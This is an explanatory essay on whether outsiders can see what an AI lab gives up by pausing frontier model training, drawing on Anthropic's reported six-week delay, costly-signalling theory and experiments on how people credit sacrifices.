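# How visible the cost of an AI training pause is to outsiders

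## What a training pause costs and who would need to see it

A training pause is an AI company's decision to temporarily stop or postpone training its most capable models. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve its security and the alignment of its models (how well their behaviour matches human values and intentions). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as a significant concession, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

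A lab that gives up something valuable for safety is harder to dismiss than one that only warns of danger, provided people can tell that it gave something up. People often can't tell that a lab gave anything up by pausing training, because of how labs make and sell their models.

### How a lab makes a model and earns from it

A frontier model (one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do) starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone who steals the weights has the model. The lab then uses reinforcement learning, giving the model tasks and rewarding good results. Staff test the model for usefulness and dangerous abilities, and often use it inside the company before releasing it. The lab then releases it, sometimes to a few chosen customers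 first. Throughout this process, the lab also runs smaller experiments, partly to plan the next big run.

Customers pay for inference, which means running a finished model to answer their requests, and most pay by the amount they use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses on usage-based fees. These figures come from the company's S-1, the prospectus a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve those customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models.

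Today's income comes from models that finished training some time ago, while most of the computing bill goes on models that nobody can buy yet. A halt in pretraining affects only the future models. When Anthropic announced its delay, its newest products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, had been on sale for three weeks, and the company withdrew nothing (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so someone who used Claude every day would have noticed no difference.

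### What the lab gives up

The carrying cost is what a lab keeps paying for chips, power and data centres whether or not it trains on them. It starts immediately and is the best documented cost of a pause. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Kahn notes that Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised its cloud suppliers however little it uses. But those bills would arrive without a pause too, so an outsider who knows the size of the commitment still can't tell whether the chips stood idle in December, ran smaller experiments or served customers. If the lab found other work for them, the pause cost it less than the full amount of those bills.

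Forgone revenue, the sales a lab would have made without the pause, comes later, no earlier than the date the missing model would have gone on sale. It leaves no record, because accounts include only sales that happened. It could still be large. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so a rival with a better model can take business quickly.

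Something like that may have happened in the third quarter of 2026, without a training pause. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% over the quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when the company's models compared less well with others, and also mentions problems over data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Since even a past slowdown has several possible explanations, nobody is likely to identify the effect of a six-week delay in a later quarter's figures with much confidence.

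The lab also starts losing some of its lead over rivals on the first day, a loss that doesn't appear in any financial statement. ABC News reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On those figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling of a related quantity, the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which the delay pushes back by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is presumably small mostly because the research continues. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale work will make up some of the delay, though far from all of it.

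These estimates don't strictly conflict. A competitor could gain weeks on Anthropic's next product while the date when dangerous AI arrives hardly changes. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, and an official trying to judge the sacrifice could end up with either one.

Finally, a pause can make staff and investors lose confidence in the company. If the company is listed, outsiders can see investors' reaction in the share price within hours. Staff leave over months, and outsiders hear about it mainly when someone chooses to announce it. Confidence can also rise, as Anthropic's share price did. Some of the unhappiness around Anthropic came from people who thought it was moving too fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some of them arguing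 that it had pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. A pause might drive away an engineer who joined to build the strongest model but keep a colleague who was about to resign over safety. Investors had some warning, since the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explain that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI.

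Even where outsiders can see a cost, they may not know why the lab bore it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious. A lab that was short of chips or stuck on a technical problem would also start its training run late, and could describe the delay as caution.

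### Ways of holding back

Stopping training is only one of the things a worried lab can do. The main options differ in how soon anyone outside would notice.

| Design | What the lab stops doing | What customers notice at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halting training while still selling | Training its next top model | Nothing |
| Release hold | Selling a finished model, or selling it widely | A model they may have heard of but can't buy |
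| Withdrawing a product on sale | Providing a service people already use | The loss of that service, the same day |
| Refusing customers | Selling to certain buyers or for certain uses | Nothing, unless they are the buyer or the dispute becomes public |
| Closing the company | Everything | The loss of every product |

Labs combine these measures. In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (software that detects harmful requests) improved, and had limited internal use of one frontier model until it could test it further. Outsiders have more evidence for judging the cost of a release hold than of a training halt, because the model exists, the lab has already paid for it, and the lab starts losing sales immediately.

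Refusing a customer can be even more visible, because the customer may complain. Anthropic would not let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Outsiders could therefore learn from the customer itself that Anthropic had lost its business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic challenged the designation in court and told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

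Withdrawing a product would show in lower revenue and customer complaints. Closing the company would be the hardest sacrifice to explain any other way, because business failure is about the only alternative explanation, but it would also end the lab's own safety research. Amodei has said only that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Who is watching

Rivals may well see the most. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing and also compete with it, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that they may "gain insight" into its computing needs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A supplier might notice if a large training cluster went idle, but not if the customer used it for other work. Rivals also learn about Anthropic's practices from job candidates. Amodei asks new recruits to tell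 the companies they turned down which practices persuaded them to join Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

Investors can read the accounts and watch the share price, but they can't tell from a quarterly total for research computing which weeks were spent on a big training run.

Officials can question labs in private, and labs do talk to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Officials have a harder time checking what labs tell them. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators, independent specialists with roughly the access of an employee. He called them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down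 and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. They can see things that officials can't, so what officials learn depends largely on what the evaluators are free to report.

The public mostly learns about a pause from the announcement and the press coverage. Nolan's *Fortune* story on the delay opened with Anthropic slowing the release of its next model, and only then explained that the company had pushed back training. The mistake is easy to make, since later training usually does mean later release. But a lab loses sales immediately when it holds back a finished model, and not when it postpones pretraining. If a specialist reporter confuses the two on the day of the news, most readers probably will too.

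### Whether one lab's pause achieves anything

Many people inside the industry want a slowdown but doubt that one company can achieve one alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace. Axios describes their problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows alone risks losing to the rest. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

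That policy also had to address a problem with its earlier version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that reaching certain capability levels would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached them. A rule that costs a company more to follow can therefore make the danger harder for outsiders to see.

The legal scholar Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also thinks a single lab's pause would accomplish little, and quotes Anthropic's view that it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. He points to a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. The one advantage his analysis gives a lone pause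 is legal, since an agreement among competitors to stop developing products could break US antitrust law, and a company that pauses by itself makes no such agreement.

People who favour a lone pause can grant that it would gain little time, because their argument is about how it would change other people's beliefs. Amodei concedes that when Anthropic talks about risk, some people accuse it of hype or of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. Those accusations are harder to make against a lab that has stopped work it badly wanted to do. Governments might conclude that the people closest to the technology are worried enough to make sacrifices for caution, and other labs would face pressure to explain why they were continuing. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, and a rival that paused first could hold it to that.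 Lifland wants a halt to AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international deal, though he means something much broader than a delay at one company.

Some evidence suggests that holding back gets attention. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that had learned to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Axios credits the disclosure with prompting the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. It's hard to know how much of that response was due to Anthropic's restraint, because a model with those abilities would have alarmed officials whether or not Anthropic was selling it.

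The sceptics have a better point about money. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), written after Anthropic first raised the idea of a coordinated pause, calls it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because that revenue would continue while its competitors paused. This objection applies only partly to a lone pause, since competitors would continue development. But the lab would still receive its revenue, so a sceptical official would want to know what it had lost.

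Anthropic's delay went beyond what some readers of its prospectus expected. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that, apart from embedded evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic unilaterally postponed a training run for six weeks, while its research and sales continued.

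## Signalling theory when the cost is partly hidden

In the essay that announced the training delay, Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the rules he wants governments to adopt. Economists would call such steps costly signals, meaning actions that reveal what someone intends because a person with other intentions would find them too expensive. This definition is stricter than the everyday idea that a big sacrifice proves good faith, so some very expensive pauses wouldn't qualify.

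### Why a large cost is not enough

Spence started signalling theory with *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which models an employer who can't tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. The employer can see how much education each applicant has. Education doesn't affect productivity in this model, but it takes time, money and effort. Each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones ½.

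Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Nobody then has a reason to get more than y*, or to stop partway, so each applicant chooses between y* and nothing:

- A less productive applicant ends up with 1 by skipping education and 2 − y* by getting it, and so skips it if y* is more than 1.
- A more productive applicant ends up with 1 by skipping it and 2 − y*/2 by getting it, and so gets it if y* is less than 2.

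If y* lies between 1 and 2, education sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer keeps finding that the pay rule was right. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium, all applicants get the same amount of education, so the employer learns nothing from it.

If education instead costs both groups 1 per unit, the more productive applicants want it only if y* is below 1, and the less productive ones skip it only if y* is above 1, so no education requirement separates them. Raising the cost equally for both groups wouldn't help. Spence's "critical assumption" is that the signal costs less for the people who have the quality the employer wants.

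For AI labs the quality in question is sincerity, meaning a willingness to give up money to reduce danger. An insincere lab only wants the reputation for doing so. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a pause costs either lab $2 billion, and that the sincere lab values the reduction in danger at $1.5 billion, so its net cost is $0.5 billion. If a reputation for safety is worth $1 billion to either lab, only the sincere lab pauses. If the reputation is worth $3 billion, both pause, and an outsider who sees a lab lose $2 billion learns nothing about its sincerity.

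So an outsider who knew exactly what a pause cost would still need to know roughly what the lab stood to gain. People who accuse Anthropic of hype are in effect claiming that the gain is large. A jump in the share price, like the one on 30 November, makes the pause harder to interpret, because the jump might be worth more to an insincere lab than the pause cost.

Frontier labs have a reason to build a reputation for honest signals that Spence's job applicants lack. The applicants are numerous and look for work rarely, whereas there are only a handful of frontier labs, and they make public promises all the time. If outsiders caught a lab faking a pause, they would probably trust its next promise less, and the prospect of losing that trust can deter faking even when the pause itself costs little.

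### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for a leader to make a threat or promise believable. A leader who sinks costs bears them up front, for instance by mobilising troops. A leader who ties hands arranges to face a penalty later for backing down, usually by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He admits that the reasoning that rules out bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

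Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's signals differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Payment depends on what the sender does later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender pays when it signals | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
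| Sender pays afterwards | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs |

If the United States builds a nuclear base in a country it has promised to defend, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. The government pays for them at once but gets something back if it carries out its threat to fight, because the shelters reduce the harm war does at home. Quek stresses that real signals usually mix several kinds of cost.

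CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the scheme to AI in its brief *Decoding Intentions*, but with looser definitions. The brief defines costly signals in general as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price "if they back down", which fits tied hands but not sunk costs, since the sender pays those either way. It defines installment costs as a price the sender pays in the future, and drops Quek's condition that the sender pays regardless of what it does next. It still gives a useful example of each type. A public commitment to test models ties a lab's hands, a large investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost, long-term verification of AI systems is an installment cost, and investment in models that people can interpret is a reducible cost. For pauses, Quek's stricter definitions work better, because outsiders often doubt whether the lab will keep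 paying.

The designs for holding back would fit into the scheme roughly as follows.

| Design | Kind of cost | What an outsider would need to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halting training while still selling | Installment (less useful work from the chips, later sales); tied hands if the lab has promised a date or condition for restarting | Whether a large training run is under way |
| Release hold | Installment (sales lost each week) | That the model is finished and customers would buy it |
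| Withdrawing a product on sale | Sunk (refunds, broken contracts), then installment (lost sales) | Customers losing the service, and the fall in revenue |
| Refusing customers | Installment (the contract's income); tied hands if the lab has published a rule | The lost contract, or a later sale that breaks the rule |
| Closing the company | Sunk | The closure |

On the day a lab announces a training halt, most of the cost still lies ahead, and the lab can avoid it by restarting early. Quek notes that when a signaller can escape later installments of the cost, it may also need to tie its hands. Anthropic had meant to start its run in November, so by the end of that month it had borne some of the delay but had only promised the rest. Saying that the delay would last at least six weeks ties the company's hands a little, provided somebody would notice an early start.

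The announcement covered more than the training run. Rojas reports that Anthropic moved over 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety-related projects such as alignment, which slows their old projects for as long as they are away. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026), the company also postponed some product launches, which carries some of the cost of a release hold. An insincere lab would want some of the delay's benefits too. Better security for the weights, one of Anthropic's two stated aims, protects the company's most valuable property whether or not it cares about public safety.

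A release hold costs a developer only the lost sales, not the money already spent on training, so CSET treats Anthropic's early decision to hold back Claude as an installment cost.

None of these designs relies mainly on reducible costs, but a lab could add a cost of this kind. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative suggestions is that the government place assets in escrow, to be returned if it kept its promise and forfeited if it didn't. A lab could likewise deposit money with an outside body and get it back once evaluators had confirmed the pause.

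The size of the deposit would depend on how well the evaluators could tell real pauses from fake ones. If a fake pause saved the lab $1 billion and the evaluators caught fakes 70% of the time, the deposit would have to exceed about $1.43 billion ($1 billion ÷ 0.7) to deter faking. If the same evaluators mistook 30% of real pauses for fakes, a lab that really paused would still lose about $430 million on average.

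With a tied-hands signal, by contrast, a lab that keeps its word incurs no penalty, so there is no cost for anyone to observe. The signal's credibility depends on whether someone would catch the lab breaking its word. A promise not to train before January is worth little if nobody could detect a training run in December. Embedded evaluators who were free to report such a run would make the promise much more believable and add very little to the cost of the pause.

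Researchers disagree about how often honest senders have a convincing signal that costs them little. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) agrees that a credible signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender and needn't cost an honest one anything, but argues that states that want to reassure others seldom have such a signal. Cutting its army, for example, exposes even an honest state to attack by third parties. Honest states therefore prefer weaker gestures, which dishonest ones can copy. A sincere AI lab has much the same problem, since a long pause exposes it to competition from rivals that keep training.

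Some honest actors send no signal. Yoder's example is the United States in the late nineteenth century, which kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained open world trade. The British therefore couldn't tell whether the Americans shared their aims or were taking advantage of them. Similarly, a lab that cares about safety might keep training because it thinks pausing alone is pointless, so a lab's failure to pause is weak evidence that it doesn't care about safety.

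Patell and Guest are more pessimistic about sunk and installment costs. A state that plans to dominate others gains more from their trust than a peaceful state does, so it will bear any cost the peaceful state would. This is the worst form of Spence's problem, because the wrong type has the stronger incentive to signal. It probably applies less to a lab's six-week pause, because a lab could expect far less from a few weeks' goodwill than a state could from overwhelming power over other countries. Their point about changing intentions applies better to labs. Governments change their aims as their personnel change, and a lab might too, so a pause under one chief executive is weak evidence of what a successor would do.

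### When the observer can't see the cost clearly

Most signalling models leave out the main difficulty in judging a pause, which is that outsiders can't fully see what it cost the lab. Jeitschko and Normann (2009) observe in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* that in the vast majority of these models, the sender controls the signal perfectly and the receiver reads it perfectly, and so knows what it cost. Real employers don't know whether a student's courses were easy or whether the student enjoys studying. Similarly, outsiders may not know whether a lab would have delayed training anyway because its chips were late.

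Jeitschko and Normann also describe Hertzendorf's earlier work on advertising. A company can signal the quality of its product by spending heavily on adverts, but viewers rarely know the budget and have to guess it from the adverts they happen to see. Someone who judges a pause from its press coverage has to guess its cost in the same way. If the range of the noise is wide enough, either type of sender could have produced anything the observer sees, so the observer can only become more or less confident about which type it is.

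In an invented example, an official initially thinks there is a 0.40 probability that a lab is sincere. A sincere lab makes a real, costly pause with probability 0.50 and otherwise carries on. An insincere lab makes a real pause with probability 0.05 and a nominal one, which costs it almost nothing, with probability 0.45. The official also has a test, perhaps based on indirect evidence of how the lab is using its chips, that flags 70% of real pauses and 30% of nominal ones.

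Bayes' rule gives the belief the official should hold after seeing some piece of evidence:

P(sincere, given the evidence) = P(sincere and evidence) ÷ [P(sincere and evidence) + P(insincere and evidence)]

| What the official sees | Sincere and evidence | Insincere and evidence | New belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the announcement | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.60 × (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.30 | 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40 |
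| The cost itself, which is real | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.20 ÷ 0.23 = 0.87 |
| The announcement and a flag | 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.60 × (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30) = 0.102 | 0.14 ÷ 0.242 = 0.58 |
| The announcement and no flag | 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 0.60 × (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.70) = 0.198 | 0.06 ÷ 0.258 = 0.23 |

The announcement alone doesn't change the official's belief that the lab is sincere, because both kinds of lab make announcements half the time. Seeing a real cost clearly more than doubles that belief. The imperfect test raises it only to 0.58, even though the sincere lab bears the same cost. The sincere lab also runs a 30% risk that the test will miss its real pause and lower the official's belief to 0.23, which is less than if the lab had announced nothing.

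In this example, making the test flag fewer nominal pauses would help more than making it catch every real one. If the test caught every real pause but still flagged 30% of nominal ones, a flag would raise the belief to only 0.64. If it still caught 70% of real pauses but flagged just 5% of nominal ones, a flag would raise the belief to 0.80. A lab in this position that wants to be believed should therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, even if some honest labs couldn't produce it either. A second flag from an independent test of the original quality would bring the belief to 0.72. Ten news stories based on the same company essay wouldn't have that effect, because they aren't independent.

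In *Noisy signaling*, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) added noise to a version of Spence's model in which the signal is pure waste. They found that as noise increases, high-quality senders must spend more to stand out. With moderate or heavy noise, a pooling equilibrium can exist alongside the separating one. A sincere lab whose costs are hard to see might therefore need a longer pause to make the same impression, or might give up trying.

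Jeitschko and Normann reach a more hopeful result, in which noise leaves only a separating equilibrium. They attribute the disagreement to what senders would do if nobody were watching. The two types would act differently in their model, but both would prefer the same action in the model of de Haan and colleagues. For labs, the question is whether a sincere one would slow down somewhat without an audience. If it would, outsiders have a real difference in behaviour to detect, even if they can't see it clearly. Pooling is a more serious possibility if every lab would continue at full speed in private.

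Officials can sometimes pay for a clearer view. In *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023), the receiver must pay a fixed cost to see the sender's message, but then sees it perfectly. The numbers above give a rough idea of what such a view might be worth if the official gains 1 by trusting a sincere lab, loses 1 by trusting an insincere one, and gets nothing by staying wary. With only the announcement, the official should stay wary. For each announced pause, the imperfect test is worth about 0.08 and a perfect view is worth 0.34, so an official who already has the test should pay up to about 0.26 more for a full audit.

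### Whether visibility attracts imitators

Making sacrifices easier to see could also backfire. If a lab gains from a reputation for sacrifice, better visibility makes that gain more certain, which may tempt insincere labs to make sacrifices too. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that this effect can be strong enough to leave the observer worse off.

In their model, an observer decides whether to approve an applicant from a signal s = e + ε/ρ, where e is the applicant's effort, ε is random noise and ρ is the precision of the observer's view. Every applicant gains 1 from approval, and an applicant of quality θ loses e/θ from effort, so better applicants lose less for the same effort. When precision is low, raising it helps the observer because fewer applicants succeed or fail by luck. When precision is already high, luck hardly matters, so reducing it further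 helps little. But effort is then rewarded more reliably, so more of the mediocre applicants make the effort, and the observer approves nearly all of them.

The losses can be large. Si and Zhou plot a case in which applicants' quality is spread evenly from 5 to 15 and only those above 11 are worth approving. By their formula, as the noise disappears, everyone above about 7.8 makes the effort. About 45% of the applicants the observer approves are then not worth approving.

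The pause example has the same weakness. In it, an insincere lab had a 0.05 chance of making a real pause, but that chance might rise if everyone could see the cost. If it rose to about 0.24, a perfectly visible pause would persuade the official no more than the imperfect flag did before.

The reply, which goes back to Spence, is that visibility lets an observer use a difference in cost between types but can't create one. In Si and Zhou's model, the imitators are applicants who fall moderately short of the standard, and the effort costs them only somewhat more than it costs good applicants. Greater precision still makes it easier to tell good applicants from very bad ones. So a lab that wants to prove its sincerity should choose sacrifices that an insincere lab would particularly dislike. Letting evaluators publish whatever they find is a plausible example, since it should cost much less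 to a lab with nothing to hide.

The conditions for the pitfall are also very different from those of a training pause. It appears only when the observer's view is already very good, whereas outsiders have a poor view of training. It also depends on the observer making a yes-or-no decision. Si and Zhou find no pitfall in a variant where the sender's reward rises steadily with its reputation. Even with a yes-or-no decision, the pitfall disappears if the observer commits to a standard in advance. A government could do something similar if, before any lab announced a pause, it published what evidence it would accept and how long a pause would have to last.

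Another reason to worry less about imitators is that an insincere lab that makes a real pause has still stopped training, so the public gets whatever safety the delay provides. In Si and Zhou's model, by contrast, effort is pure waste. The harm would come if officials then supervised the insincere lab more lightly because it had paused.

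## Experiments on whether people notice and credit a sacrifice

Signalling models assume that an observer who can see a cost takes it into account. Psychologists have tested whether people notice what they give up when they choose, and political scientists have tested whether people find a threat more believable when they know it was costly.

### Opportunity cost neglect

An opportunity cost is the value of what someone gives up by choosing one thing over another, like the salary a student doesn't earn while at university. An out-of-pocket cost is money someone pays. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) proposed that shoppers often don't think of opportunity costs. One of the researchers had spent nearly an hour in a shop, unable to choose between a $1,000 stereo and a $700 one. The salesman then suggested comparing the $1,000 stereo with the $700 one plus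 $300 worth of CDs, and the researcher bought the cheaper stereo within moments.

In the first experiment, 150 students imagined finding a DVD they had long wanted on sale for $14.99. Some chose between buying it and not buying it, while the others chose between buying it and keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. In the first group, 75% chose to buy the DVD, compared with 55% in the second. The two versions offer the same choice, so the difference suggests that some students didn't think about other uses for the money unless reminded. Four more experiments gave similar results.

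| Choice | Participants | Reminder | Chose the cheaper item without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two iPods | 196 people online | $100 left in cash | 37% | 73% |
| Two mugs, for real money | 88 students | $6.01 left to spend | 40% | 60% |
| Two stereos | 110 business students | $300 left | 59% | 82% |
| Two phones | 150 students | Listing other things they would like to buy for about $20 | 30% | 47% |

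The iPod percentages leave out the roughly half of participants who wanted neither.

Thinking harder about the choice did little to make people consider what else they could buy. In another stereo experiment, some Yale students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option before choosing, and the reminder still raised the cheaper stereo's share from 70% to 86%. Only 13% of the students who saw no reminder mentioned anything else they could buy with the money, compared with 30% of those who saw one.

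A third group of the business students read that they could "spend $300 more" on the better stereo, and 51% of them chose the cheaper one, which was not significantly different from the 59% who did so with no prompt. The $300 affected choices only when the wording presented it as money left over. A lab that publishes the dollar cost of a pause may therefore get little credit unless it also explains what it would have done with the money. Amodei did something similar, with time instead of money, when he compared six weeks to the few months that usually separate the leading American labs.

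Later research found a much smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments with 12,093 participants in five countries. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 0.45 to 0.85 in the original paper, and it fell to 0.16 without the original experiments. If 75% of people would buy a DVD without a reminder, an effect of 0.22 would lower that to about 67%, and an effect of 0.16 to about 69%. So a reminder changes the decision of perhaps six to eight people in a hundred, whereas the first experiment suggested twenty. The 0.16 estimate is probably closer to the truth, because the original samples were small and the statistical signs of missing null results were no longer significant once the original experiments were excluded.

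Forgone revenue is an opportunity cost in this sense. The lab never pays it, so readers have no reason to think of it unless the lab or a journalist brings it up. People are more likely to notice the carrying cost because the lab pays it out of pocket, even though it is the cost that the pause did least to cause.

Shoppers are an imperfect comparison, because most participants were deciding how to use their own money or time, while an outsider is estimating someone else's loss. Experiments on public policy are closer, since participants decide about money that isn't theirs. Maguire and colleagues expected more neglect in these experiments but found somewhat less, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Results also varied among the policy studies, with one finding no effect, another a moderate one, and a third, on criminal punishment, quite a large one.

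Outsiders also lack information that shoppers have. A shopper who forgets what else $14.99 could buy can work it out as soon as the question comes up, but an outsider who hears that a lab has lost sales still doesn't know whether it lost $100 million or $10 billion.

### Costly threats

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) tested sunk costs as signals in games where one player could threaten another and pay to back up the threat. In theory, only players with strong resolve should have paid. Senders behaved roughly as predicted, since those randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid, and about half gave way to a threat that had cost nothing. A lab that knows exactly what a pause has cost it could, like these senders, expect credibility that outsiders don't give it.

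The cost may have been too small to impress anyone, at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the paper that set out four kinds of costly signal, Quek also tested larger costs, on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Each then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

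| Kind of cost | What participants read about Country X | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | It has paid and can't recover the money | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | It will pay only if it fails to carry out the threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | It will pay over time, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | It has paid, and recovers the money if it carries out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

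High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable. Low costs of either kind didn't, and average believability scores dropped a little, though not by enough to rule out chance. Participants knew that the cost scale went up to 10, so a country with a cost of 2 may have looked half-hearted. Someone who thinks a serious pause would last a year might react the same way to a six-week pause.

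Only reducible costs worked at both levels, which mildly supports the idea that a lab could back a pause with a refundable deposit.

Installment costs, the main kind in a training halt or a release hold, had the weakest effect. A high installment cost raised the score by only 0.35, which could easily be chance (p = 0.147). Quek infers that people discount costs the sender hasn't yet incurred, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Each group had only about 140 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation, the difference between 0.35 and the 0.85 for sunk costs could also be chance.

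The scores for a cost of 0 are another reason for caution. In each of the four experiments, some participants read about a threat that cost Country X nothing, yet their average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the experiments. That 1.34-point spread is larger than the effect of a high cost in every experiment except the one on reducible costs. Quek assigned people to the experiments at random, so the most likely explanation is the wording. Perhaps mentioning any penalty for backing down, even a penalty of zero, makes a threat sound more serious. If so, people's reactions to a pause may depend about as much on how the lab describes it as on what the lab gave up.

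Labs mostly want to persuade officials, who might be better at interpreting signals than people in an online sample. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) reports a survey experiment with decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved a country seemed to the decision-makers and to the public. This suggests that results from ordinary adults are a reasonable first guess at how politicians would respond. But Quek points out that earlier experiments, including this one, compared a costly signal only with a free signal or no signal, so they can't show how large a cost has to be before it persuades anyone.

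A training pause is probably harder to believe than a military threat. Quek told participants what Country X had given up, whereas outsiders have to guess what a lab has lost by pausing. The participants also only had to predict whether Country X would fight. People judging a lab want to know its motives, and a lab can gain customers and investors by looking responsible.

*Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviews the examples of sunk-cost signals in the mainstream international relations literature and finds almost none that are clear-cut. A training pause also mixes kinds of cost that Quek's experiments deliberately kept apart.

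### What Americans think of AI companies

Participants in Quek's experiments had no earlier opinion of Country X, but many Americans already distrust AI companies. The polling firm Civiqs surveyed Americans between April and August 2025, and its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) describes a trust problem that goes beyond any single company. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four respondents said technology companies weren't doing enough to prevent harm.

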